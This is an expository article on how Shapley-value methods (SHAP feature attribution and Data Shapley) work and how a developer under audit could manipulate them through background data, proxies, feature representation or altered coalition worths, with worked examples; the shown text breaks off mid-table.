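# Can Shapley attribution of model behaviour resist manipulation by the audited developer?

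## How Shapley attribution works and what an audited developer controls

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the result of a joint effort among the participants. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together. Economists applied it to cost sharing and the division of profits. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain a model's output, by dividing that output among input features such as an applicant's age and income, and to value training data, by dividing a model's performance among the people or organisations whose data trained it.

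Shapley attribution owes its reputation to theorems showing that it is the only rule that meets each of several short lists of plausible fairness conditions. Some of those conditions seem to protect against anyone trying to shift credit. But the theorems assume a complete list of what every group of participants could achieve. In an audit of an AI system, that list often comes from the developer under examination, or from an auditor working with a model and data that the developer supplied.

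### Sharing the worth of a game

A coalitional game consists of a set of players N and a number v(S), the worth, for every subset S of them. Game theorists call such a subset a coalition and set the worth of the empty coalition at zero. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in worth when that player joins. The Shapley value is the average of a player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could join one by one. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula, for player i in a game with n players:

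$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction in front of the bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before player i.

Suppose three clinics, A, B and C, hold patient records, and a buyer will pay for a diagnostic model according to how well it works. A model trained on A's records alone earns $6,000, one trained on B's alone earns $12,000, and one trained on C's alone earns nothing. A model trained on A's and B's records earns $30,000, on A's and C's $18,000, on B's and C's $12,000, and on all three clinics' records $48,000. The clinics can join in six different orders.

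| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| B, C, A | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 8 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. B's records earn twice as much as A's on their own, but A and B receive the same share because A's records combine better with C's. C's records earn nothing alone and add nothing to B's, but C receives 8 because its records add value once A's are present.

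Shapley showed in 1953 that only one rule satisfies four axioms. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) states them as follows.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the worth of all players together.
- Symmetry: two players receive the same share if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a player who never changes the worth of any coalition receives nothing.
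- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

Basteck and Huettner regard additivity as technically convenient but less compelling as a standard of fairness than the other three. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* that it has a practical use when one dataset serves several applications, because an accountant can work out the shares for each application separately and add them up.

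All four axioms concern how the shares are calculated from the worths. If the buyer in the example had misjudged the worth of the model trained on A and C, or if somebody had altered that figure, the rule would divide the wrong game just as exactly. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) argues that, in data valuation generally, the axioms secure certain kinds of equity within a given game but leave open whether the process that produced the game was fair.

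### Features as players

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the family of methods that made Shapley values a standard tool for explaining individual predictions. The players are the model's input features, and the amount to divide is the gap between the model's output for one person and its average output.

A difficulty arises at once, because most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. One older method trained a separate model for every subset of features. SHAP keeps the one finished model and fills the gaps. To find the worth of a coalition S, the analyst holds the features in S at the values of the person in question, draws values for all the other features from a reference sample known as the background data, runs the model on the resulting mixtures, and averages the outputs:

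$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here f is the model, x is the person's data, and X is a random draw from the background data that supplies the values for features outside S. *Interval-valued SHAP* calls this mixture of x and X a "hybrid vector". The empty coalition is worth the model's average output on the background data, so the analyst subtracts that baseline from every coalition's worth to make the empty coalition worth zero.

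In a simple example, a lender's model outputs 1 (reject) for anyone who is over 60 and has debts, and 0 for everyone else. The applicant is over 60 and has debts. The background data contain four people: one over 60 without debts, two younger people with debts, and one younger person without. The model rejects none of them, so the baseline is 0. Fixing only the applicant's age and taking debts from the four background rows gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. Fixing only the applicant's debts gives one rejection in four, an average of 0.25. Fixing both gives 1. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be fixed gives age 0.625 and debts 0.375.

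Suppose the background data is replaced with four people who are all over 60 and have no debts. The baseline is still 0 and the applicant's output is still 1, but filling in the applicant's age no longer changes anything, since everyone in the background data is already over 60. Age is now a null player, so its share drops to zero and debt receives the full 1. The lender's rule has not changed, and it still rejects an older applicant with debts but not a younger one with debts.

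The analyst chooses whether to draw the absent features independently of the present ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three versions. The marginal, or interventional, version draws them independently. The conditional version averages only over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S, and the third version uses one fixed reference point instead of a sample. In the toy case with the first background sample, the conditional version gives age and debt 0.5 each, because no one in that sample is both over 60 and in debt. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are statistically independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP through the conditional average, then assumed independence to simplify the estimation. The interventional version is now the common one, and the widely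 used Python package implements it, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026).

The uniqueness theorem has the same dependence. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given way of mapping "present" and "absent" onto model inputs, only one attribution satisfies their three conditions, the first of which is essentially efficiency. A different mapping yields a different unique attribution.

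Even an honestly computed SHAP value supports fewer conclusions than a reader may draw from it. Günther and colleagues take a heart-disease model and plot the SHAP values for age across similar patients. In one case the plotted values rise with age, but the model's predicted risk for the patient in question falls when they raise only that patient's age. This can happen because each feature's SHAP value generally depends on all the other features too, so a change in age also changes the SHAP values of features such as exercise-induced angina. A feature's SHAP value depends on that feature alone only if the model is additive, meaning that it sums separate effects of single features. An auditor who concludes from a small SHAP value for age that age hardly matters is therefore assuming properties of the model that the value does not establish.

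### Training data as players

The second game resembles the example of the clinics. The players are training examples or whole datasets, and v(S) is the score of a model trained only on the data in S. When the Shapley value divides the game's worth, the method is called Data Shapley. The rule that produces the score is the utility function. Diehl and Wilson write it as the composition U = V ∘ A, where a learning algorithm A turns the subset into a model and a performance metric V, such as test accuracy, turns the model into a number.

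Jia and colleagues encountered the problem while building a data market with a large US hospital. Patients contribute parts of their medical records, analysts pay to train models on those records, and the market has to pass the payment back to the patients. Diehl and Wilson list other uses researchers have proposed, including deciding which data to acquire and filtering out low-value examples.

Computing a coalition's worth in the feature game takes some queries to one finished model, while in the data game it generally requires a new training run. The number of coalitions also doubles with every added player, so practitioners estimate Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. The basic method, permutation sampling, repeatedly adds the data in a random order and records each change in score. For N data points, it needs on the order of N² log N evaluations of the utility function to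 reach a given accuracy. Jia and colleagues reduce this to about N(log N)² with a scheme adapted from group testing. SHAP software has a milder version of the same problem and can also sample coalitions. Auditors therefore often receive estimates, which depend on the number of samples drawn as well as on the game.

Data valuation also uses relatives of the Shapley value. A semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on the size of the coalition that the player joins:

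$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to one over all the coalitions S that player i could join. For the Shapley value, the weight on a coalition of size k is w_k = 1 / (n · C(n−1, k)), where C(n−1, k) counts the coalitions of size k among the other players, so every coalition size receives the same total weight. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, 1/2^(n−1), so the middle sizes, which have the most coalitions, receive the most total weight. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest coalition, so a player's value is the worth the full group loses when that player alone drops out. The three methods give these results for the three clinics.

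| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 20 | 20 | 8 | 48 |
| Banzhaf | 19.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 46.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 36 | 30 | 18 | 84 |

Only the Shapley row adds up to the 48 that the buyer pays. Leave-one-out also breaks the tie between A and B. The mismatch in totals is awkward for a payment scheme because someone must decide how to rescale the values. It matters less for ranking or filtering data. Diehl and Wilson observe that accuracy points are not money to be divided, and that many researchers have therefore stopped insisting on efficiency and look at a data point's rank instead.

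### Who asks for attributions

The developer builds the model and, in the data game, usually assembles the training set. The auditor, who may be a regulator, a court's expert or a hired firm, wants to know what drives the model's outputs or whether the payments for data are right. The data contributor supplies training data and expects credit or money for it. An audited developer is one whose model or data payments are being examined and who supplies some or all of the inputs to the attribution.

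Under the EU AI Act (official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*), a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The article does not prescribe Shapley or any other attribution method. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so a bank that bought its credit model must explain the model's decisions even though another company knows better how the model works.

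According to Günther and colleagues, Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and the instructions for use must contain the information deployers need to do so. Günther and colleagues suggest that a deployer could use this material to build its explanation to the affected person, in which case the developer's account of the model would reach that person through the deployer.

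These provider duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the high-risk requirements on Annex III systems, which include those for credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Günther and colleagues give 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products that EU safety law already covers. European standards bodies are still drafting the technical standards that providers will probably rely on. Separately, the General Data Protection Regulation requires some form of explanation for solely automated decisions, and Günther and colleagues cite the EU Court of Justice's 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling for this duty.

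US discrimination law gives companies a motive to monitor their attributions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) points out that feature attributions can reveal decisions based on age, gender or race, which the doctrine of disparate treatment may forbid.

If a rule requires a developer to explain a decision but doesn't specify the method, the developer can choose one, and that choice can change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

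### What an interested party can control

Even after the parties agree on a Shapley method, seven things can still affect how well the attribution score the auditor receives reflects the real system. The developer may control all seven, and a data contributor may control some.

| Control point | What it determines | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Every worth in the feature game, including outputs for mixed inputs that match no real person | Developer |
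| Background data | The values that stand in for absent features | Developer, or an auditor sampling from the developer's records |
| Feature representation | Whether age, for example, enters in years or in brackets, and race as few or many categories | Developer |
| List of players | Which features or contributors count as separate players | Developer; contributors who register under several names |
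| Utility function | How a subset of data becomes a model and then a score | Whoever runs the valuation |
| Reported numbers | The figures that enter the calculation or leave it | Developer or contributor |
| The computation itself | The code, the sampled coalitions and the number of samples | Whoever runs it |

Researchers have demonstrated attacks through several of these. Hwang and colleagues review earlier work that manipulated SHAP through the model and the background data, and add an attack through feature representation. Diehl and Wilson demonstrate one through the utility function, in which a "bad-faith valuator" searches defensible scoring rules for one that favours chosen contributors.

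Several of these control points involve choices that an honest analyst must also make. Grouping ages into brackets, for example, is routine data preparation. Any valuation of training data needs a rule for scoring a model trained on only a few examples, and Diehl and Wilson argue that a good-faith valuator has no principled guidance for choosing one. An unusual choice is therefore not proof of manipulation. But if the developer misreports the model's outputs, an auditor with access to the model can check the report against it.

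How a party uses its control depends on its aim, which may be to hide a feature's influence. Hwang and colleagues imagine a lender that has wrongly rejected an applicant named Ann, finds that SHAP gives her age high importance, and worries about a lawsuit. Without changing the model, the lender looks for a way to present the data that makes age count for less. Analysts usually judge importance by the absolute size of a SHAP value, so the lender wants age's share close to zero, whatever its sign. Under efficiency, the total is fixed as long as the output and the baseline don't change, so whatever age loses is redistributed among the other features.

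The other aim is to raise a share, usually because payment depends on it. A contributor may want a larger payment for its records, or a developer that also owns part of the training data may want its own portion to look valuable. The measure of success depends on the scheme. Diehl and Wilson distinguish a group's total value, which matters when payments are proportional, from a data point's rank and from whether the point is kept when a buyer discards the lowest-valued data.

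A modeller can want a group of features to look important. Basteck and Huettner describe a pharmaceutical company whose model predicts patients' health from treatments and personal characteristics such as weight. The company wants the treatments to receive as much of the credit as possible, so it might engineer the treatment features differently to shift explanatory worth from one to another. Basteck and Huettner argue that the Shapley value blocks this manoeuvre because it is reallocation-proof, meaning that moving worth among a group's own subsets cannot raise the group's total share if the other features' contributions stay the same.

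## What reallocation-proofness and marginality guarantee

Reallocation-proofness, a recent axiom, prevents a group from changing outsiders' shares by rearranging its own worth. It is related to marginality, an older axiom that protects a single player's share from changes elsewhere in the game. For efficient rules, the two conditions are nearly equivalent.

### Shares that follow a player's own contributions

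Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, set out to derive the Shapley value without additivity. Take two games v and w with the same players, and write F for any allocation rule. The rule is strongly monotonic if a player whose marginal contributions are all at least as large in v as in w never receives less in v:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\ge\; w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)\ \text{ for all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F_i(v) \ge F_i(w)$$

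Marginality replaces the inequalities in strong monotonicity with equalities. If player i makes identical marginal contributions in two games, i receives the same share in both. Every strongly monotonic rule satisfies marginality, because equal contributions make the inequality between the shares hold in both directions.

Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that is strongly monotonic, a theorem usually cited to its 1985 journal version. He remarked that the proof needs only marginality. Shapley's axioms already imply marginality. If a player's marginal contributions are the same in games v and w, that player is a null player in the difference game v − w and receives nothing there. By additivity, the player's shares in v and w are then equal. Young's theorem shows that marginality, together with efficiency and symmetry, also implies additivity.

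Dividends make the proof short. A coalition's dividend is the part of its worth that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. A single player's dividend is its worth, and a larger coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. The dividends for the three clinics in the earlier example, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| Coalition | Worth | Dividend |
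|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 30 | 12 |
| A, C | 18 | 12 |
| B, C | 12 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 48 | 6 |

The Shapley value splits each dividend d(S) equally among the members of the coalition that produces it:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{d(S)}{|S|}$$

Clinic A therefore receives 6 + 12/2 + 12/2 + 6/3 = 20, as before. A player's marginal contributions are sums of the dividends of coalitions that contain the player, so marginality means that the player's share can depend only on those dividends.

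Suppose a rule is efficient, symmetric and satisfies marginality. In a game where every worth is zero, symmetry gives everyone the same share and efficiency makes that share zero. Suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value on all games with at most k nonzero dividends, and consider a game with k + 1. If some coalition with a nonzero dividend does not include player i, deleting that dividend leaves i's contributions unchanged. By marginality, neither i's share nor i's Shapley value changes, and the two are equal in the smaller game, so they are equal in the original. Any remaining players belong to every coalition with a nonzero dividend, so they are interchangeable. Symmetry gives them equal shares and efficiency fixes the total of those shares, so they also receive their Shapley values. By induction, the rule matches the Shapley value on every game. Young's own proof is longer because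 it stays within superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose worth by merging.

### Moving worth inside a group

Young's axioms compare one player's position in two games. Basteck and Huettner ask instead what a group of players can gain by acting together to change the game. Let M be the group, v the original game and w the game after the change. Reallocation-proofness applies when two conditions hold:

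- the group as a whole is worth the same in both games, so w(M) = v(M);
- every player outside M makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition in both games.

The group's total share must then be the same in v and w. Requiring only that the group not gain would be enough, because any change of this kind can be reversed by another of the same kind, and a loss from one would be a gain from the other. The two conditions also imply that the worth of all players together stays fixed, because the outsiders can join M one at a time and add the same amounts as before.

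Basteck and Huettner see a practical reason for the axiom in superadditive games. A group may claim that some of its members can produce more on their own than they really can. It can make the claim come true by secretly staying together and assigning part of its joint worth to those members. Outsiders cannot observe this, so the only protection is a rule under which the group gains nothing from the claim.

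The proof that the Shapley value meets the axiom takes a few lines. Add up the shares of the members of M, and sort the dividends by whether the coalition behind them lies wholly inside the group:

$$\sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq M} d(T) \;+\; \sum_{R \not\subseteq M} \frac{|R \cap M|}{|R|}\, d(R)$$

A coalition inside M divides its dividend entirely among group members, so the first sum is v(M), which the first condition holds fixed. Each coalition in the second sum contains an outsider, and the second condition fixes all the outsiders' contributions, so it also fixes these dividends. Neither sum can therefore change, however the group rearranges the dividends inside M.

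To illustrate the axiom, suppose an advertiser wants to divide the credit for its sales among three channels, search, email and display ads. Search and email move 12 units of worth between their own subsets, so that email alone appears to earn 12 more while the pair earns the same as before. To keep display's contributions unchanged, email and display together must also earn 12 more. Email's own dividend then rises by 12 and the dividend of the search–email pair falls by 12. Search and email split the pair's dividend equally, so email gains 6 overall and search loses 6. The pair's total and display's share stay the same.

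The outcome changes if the move also alters email's synergy with display. If email alone earns 12 more but the joint worth of email and display stays the same, four dividends change. Display then adds 12 less to email than before, which breaks the second condition.

| Dividend | Change | Search | Email | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | +12 | 0 | +12 | 0 |
| Search, email | −12 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
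| Email, display | −12 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| All three | +12 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Net effect | 0 | −2 | +4 | −2 |

Search and email together gain 2, and display loses 2. The total worth of the three channels and the worth of the search–email pair are both unchanged, so anyone who checked only those two figures would see nothing wrong.

A stricter axiom, strong reallocation-proofness, could forbid this as well. But Basteck and Huettner prove that with three or more players, the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it is equal division, which gives every player v(N)/n regardless of what anyone contributes. The argument applies the axiom to the group of everyone except one player i. A group that may freely alter its synergies with i can change the worth of almost every coalition, so i's share can depend only on what i earns alone, what all the others earn together without i, and what everyone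 earns together. A game in which all players are interchangeable can have the same three values. Player i must receive an equal share in that game, and therefore in the original game too.

In the clinic example, A's three numbers are 6, 12 and 48. A would have the same numbers in a game where any single clinic earns 6, any two earn 12 and all three earn 48, and each clinic receives 16 in that game. The strong axiom would therefore give A 16 in the real game, and the same reasoning gives B and C 16 each. Equal division is useless as an explanation of a model, because a feature that the model ignores would receive as much credit as the one that decides the outcome. Any efficient and symmetric rule that responds to contributions must allow some manipulation of this kind.

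### Characterising the Shapley value by its immunity

Reallocation-proofness concerns changes that leave the group's worth intact, but a group might also try to gain by appearing less productive. Weak coalitional monotonicity rules that out by requiring that if the worth v(M) of one coalition M falls and every other worth stays the same, the members of M must not receive more in total. The Shapley value satisfies this axiom because v(M) has a plus sign in the formula for each member of M and a minus sign in the formula for each outsider.

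Basteck and Huettner replace additivity with these two axioms and prove that, unless there are exactly two players, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom, reallocation-proofness and weak coalitional monotonicity. The theorem holds for all games and also when restricted to superadditive games. None of the five axioms is redundant. For instance, equal division satisfies all of them except the null player axiom, and the nucleolus, which makes the most dissatisfied coalition as satisfied as possible, violates only reallocation-proofness.

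With two players, reallocation-proofness adds no constraint. A group of one has no subsets to move worth between, and for a group of two the axiom only repeats efficiency. Basteck and Huettner give another rule for this case, which awards any gains from cooperation to the player who earns more alone. If one player earns 10, the other 4 and both together 20, this rule awards 16 and 4, while the Shapley value awards 13 and 7. Young's theorem still holds for two players because marginality excludes this other rule.

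Basteck and Huettner prove that, for efficient rules, reallocation-proofness is equivalent to a weaker form of marginality called constrained marginality. Constrained marginality requires a player's share to stay the same only if both the player's own contributions and the worth of all players together stay the same.

Given efficiency, reallocation-proofness implies constrained marginality. If player i's contributions and v(N) do not change, the others' joint worth does not change either, because it equals v(N) minus i's contribution when joining last. Reallocation-proofness, applied to the others as the group M with i as the only outsider, then fixes the group's total share, and efficiency fixes i's share. Conversely, if a group rearranges its worth under the two conditions of reallocation-proofness, no outsider's contributions change, and neither does v(N). Constrained marginality therefore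 fixes each outsider's share, and by efficiency the group's total stays the same.

The weaker condition avoids a result of full marginality that can look odd. Suppose clinic B's records are so badly mislabelled that every coalition containing B is worth 30 less. The three clinics together now earn 18 instead of 48. A's contributions have not changed, so under marginality A is still due 20, more than the buyer pays for the whole model, while B would owe 10. Van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2013), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, call strong monotonicity "a very strong requirement" because it applies whatever amount there is to divide. They study mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division, which satisfy a milder condition: a player must not lose if neither the player's contributions nor the total falls. These mixtures are all reallocation-proof, because the Shapley value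 and equal division both are. Among them, only the pure Shapley value satisfies the null player axiom.

Marginality does not require efficiency, but a semivalue that is not efficient can lose reallocation-proofness. Every semivalue satisfies Young's marginality condition because it is a weighted average of the player's own contributions. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025) uses the fact that the Banzhaf value satisfies it in measuring how far sets of axioms conflict. In the advertising example, moving 12 units the other way, from email's own dividend to that of the search–email pair, leaves the pair's Shapley total unchanged. Under leave-one-out, search's value is the worth of all three channels minus the worth of email and display together. The latter falls by 12, so search gains 12 while email's value does not change, and the pair's total rises by 12. The Banzhaf value has a similar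 weakness in groups of three, because it distributes all of a pair's dividend but only three quarters of a trio's. Shifting 12 units from the trio's dividend to a pair's raises the group's total by 3. Data valuers who drop efficiency because they care only about rankings also lose this protection.

Basteck and Huettner posted their paper in October 2023. In April 2026 the bibliographic index EconPapers listed it as a preprint, with no journal version or citations. The full characterisation has a long proof by induction, but an audit would rely on two results, that the Shapley value is reallocation-proof and that reallocation-proofness is equivalent to constrained marginality. Both follow from the short arguments above, which readers can check.

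### A protected feature and its proxies

Neither Basteck and Huettner nor Young works through an audit, so the reading that follows is an inference from their definitions.

Suppose the players are a model's features, the law protects age, and the group is every feature except age. The developer may shift worth among income, debts, postcode and the other features in any way, but age keeps its share as long as its own marginal contributions stay the same. Full marginality extends this to cases where the other features' joint worth also changes. A lender therefore cannot dilute the SHAP value of age just by making the model's use of other features look more elaborate.

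That rules out some tricks, but not the change of background data in the earlier lender example. The new sample reduced all of age's contributions to zero, so age's share could fall to zero without violating marginality.

In a model with ten features, age makes 512 marginal contributions, one for each subset of the other nine. Its contributions to the empty coalition and to all nine other features each receive a weight of 1/10, while its contribution to a particular set of four receives 1/1,260. A developer who wants to reduce age's share therefore gains the most by changing what age contributes when it is added first or last. Each of the 512 contributions depends on the model's output for at least one hybrid vector that mixes the applicant's data with the background data.

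Developers can also exploit proxies. Suppose a model uses both age and years since leaving school, which largely tracks age. If the developer retrains the model to rely on the proxy instead of age, credit can move from age to the proxy while every other feature's contributions stay the same. Reallocation-proofness guarantees that the two features' combined share stays the same if their joint worth does. It doesn't limit how that share is split between them, so age could drop from 0.4 to zero while the proxy rises from zero to 0.4.

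An auditor can respond by adding up the shares of age and its proxies, since the axiom protects the sum. This requires a complete list of the proxies. If the auditor misses one, credit can move out of the group to the omitted feature. If the auditor counts every feature that correlates with age, the group may grow to include every feature in the model. In that case the axiom guarantees only efficiency, meaning that the shares add up to the total, which the auditor already knew.

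Neither reallocation-proofness nor marginality protects a feature's rank, so a feature can come to look less important even if its share does not change. Suppose age has a SHAP value of 0.3 and seven other features have 0.1 each, so age ranks first. The other seven values can change to 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and four zeros, which still add up to 0.7. Age still has 0.3, but it now ranks fourth by absolute size, and an explanation that lists only the top three features would leave it out.

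Basteck and Huettner acknowledge that the Shapley value remains "susceptible to coalitional manipulations" that affect a set of features' synergies with the features outside it. They maintain that no other general and plausible rule offers more immunity, and they call for studies of how people might manipulate the game in particular applications. The axioms also compare only games with the same list of players, so they do not cover cases where a developer or contributor changes that list.

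### Different games with the same shares

Marginality guarantees that a player who makes the same contributions in two games gets the same share in both, but the converse does not hold. A Shapley attribution for ten features consists of ten numbers, while the underlying game has 1,023 worths, one for each non-empty coalition, so many different games must produce the same attribution.

One way to construct them follows from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, 2026), which shows that the Shapley value depends only on the odd component of the game. For each coalition, this component is half the difference between the coalition's worth and the worth of everyone outside it. Adding the same amount to both worths therefore leaves the shares unchanged. If A's records alone earned 16 instead of 6, and B's and C's together earned 22 instead of 12, the clinics would still receive 20, 20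 and 8. Computing a second semivalue, such as the leave-one-out value, would reveal this particular change, since A's would fall from 36 to 26.

Some changes to a game leave every semivalue unchanged. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) shows that all semivalues together reveal only each player's total dividend at each coalition size. Those totals determine the game only when it has at most three players. In larger games, a group of four can rearrange its internal synergies without changing any member's attribution.

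Suppose a credit model has two interactions, one between age and income and one between postcode and debts, each with a dividend of 0.2. The developer changes the model so that age interacts with postcode instead, and income with debts, with the same dividends. Each feature still belongs to exactly one interacting pair and still receives 0.1 from it. The Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values are all unchanged, although the model now treats older people differently depending on where they live. For an auditor concerned with discrimination, that could be the most important fact about the model. The credit model illustrates the theorem, which Fried states for data markets and the division of a surplus.

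The problem persists even under a strong regularity condition such as convexity, which requires that a player's contribution never shrink when the coalition it joins grows. Fried starts from the convex game in which a coalition of k players is worth k², adds a small rearrangement of this kind, and obtains a different convex game in which every semivalue gives each player the same value as before.

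An auditor can see more by asking for interaction indices, which measure the synergy of pairs, triples or larger sets of features. Fried shows that if the auditor examines interactions among up to d features, no rearrangement among 2d + 1 or fewer features can stay hidden, but one among 2d + 2 can. Checking pairs, for example, exposes any rearrangement among five or fewer features but can miss one among six.

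How much this matters for real models is less certain. Fried measured what fraction of a ten-player game the semivalues capture. The fraction was 0.90 or more for most of the classical examples, such as sharing the cost of an airport runway or weighted voting, but only 0.089 for a random game. Fried expects feature attribution and data markets to resemble the random game more than the runway game, but measured only stylised games, not trained models. The results also depend on the measure used, since a random game scores 0.64 when the same calculation uses dividends instead of worths.

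### Any division is the Shapley value of some game

So far the original shares have been fixed and the game has varied. An audited developer may instead want a game that produces the shares it prefers, and such a game always exists.

Any numbers x₁ to xₙ that add up to v(N) define a game in which each coalition is worth the sum of its members' numbers. All players together are worth v(N), as in the true game. Player i adds xᵢ to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value, which is an average of those contributions, is xᵢ. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms*, call such a game additive. They say a rule has the "inessential game property" if it gives each player xᵢ in every such game. The Shapley value has this property, as would any sensible rule for rewarding contributions.

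No axiom constrains which game someone submits. This argument is elementary, and its application to audits is again an inference. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) highlights a premise that Shapley listed first and later authors came to consider obsolete: the value depends only on the coalitions' worths, not on how those worths arose. The same theorem therefore covers runways, votes and medical records, and it applies to invented worths as well as measured ones.

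An additive game might look suspicious, because real features and datasets usually interact. A developer can avoid that suspicion by keeping the true synergies and changing only what each player is worth alone. Suppose the developer owns clinic C and wants to move 6 of A's payment to C. It subtracts 6 from the value of every coalition that contains A and adds 6 to the value of every coalition that contains C.

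| Coalition | True worth | Altered worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 6 |
| A, B | 30 | 24 |
| A, C | 18 | 18 |
| B, C | 12 | 18 |
| A, B, C | 48 | 48 |

The Shapley values are now 14, 20 and 14 instead of 20, 20 and 8. The dividend of every group of two or more clinics is the same as in the true game. A test for superadditivity would not help either, because a game adjusted this way is superadditive if and only if it was before, as Basteck and Huettner note in their proofs.

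A developer can also shift credit without singling out any player. Funaki and colleagues prove that every efficient, linear and symmetric rule is the Shapley value of a modified game, in which each coalition's worth is multiplied by a factor that depends only on the coalition's size and equals 1 for the full set of players. If the developer halves the worth of every incomplete coalition in the true game, the clinics receive 18, 18 and 12, which is the average of the Shapley value and equal division. The developer has in effect replaced the agreed rule while still running Shapley software, and C's payment rises by half although the price of the finished model is unchanged.

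In either case, the evidence of the alteration is in the worths of the smaller coalitions. An auditor who trained a model on A's records alone would find that it earns $6,000, but the first altered table lists $0 and the halved one lists $3,000.

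## Feature attribution depends on model answers to unrealistic inputs

Feature attribution calculates the worths of the smaller coalitions from the model's outputs on mixed inputs, which combine the applicant's values with values from the background data. An auditor with access to the model can rerun it on these inputs. But many of the inputs describe people who could not exist, so the auditor has no correct outputs to compare with the model's.

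### Why SHAP needs mixed inputs

SHAP needs a worth for every coalition of features, but a trained model accepts only complete inputs. Suppose an applicant is 62 and has worked for 40 years, and one person in the background data is 21 and has worked for two. To find the worth of the applicant's employment history without the applicant's age, the software combines 40 years of work with an age of 21 and runs the model on this impossible combination. With ten features and 100 background rows, an exact calculation for one applicant can involve 102,200 mixtures. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows the same problem with images of handwritten digits. Combining some pixels of one digit with pixels from others usually produces an image that doesn't look like a digit.

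Developers train and test models on real data, which doesn't settle how a model should respond to unrealistic inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model can have zero error on the training and test data and still have very different Shapley values from the true function it imitates, because the two may differ on all other inputs.

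The Shapley axioms don't remove the dependence on unrealistic inputs, because they apply to any set of coalition worths. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output for the background rows. The applicant and the background rows are real inputs, but the split among features also depends on the model's outputs for rows that mix the applicant's values with background values.

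### Two features that are always equal

The smallest example has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. Both are 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the other half. A model outputs 1 for the input (1,1) and 0 for (0,0), and the auditor wants to explain the output for (1,1). That output exceeds the average by 1/2, which Shapley attribution divides between the two features.

No real case has the values (1,0) or (0,1), but SHAP needs the model's outputs for both. Call them a and b. Holding x₁ at 1 and drawing x₂ from the background data gives an average output of (1 + a)/2, and holding x₂ at 1 gives (1 + b)/2. The Shapley formula then yields

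$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 - a + b}{4}$$

| Model | Output for (1,0) | Output for (0,1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| f = x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| f = x₁ · x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

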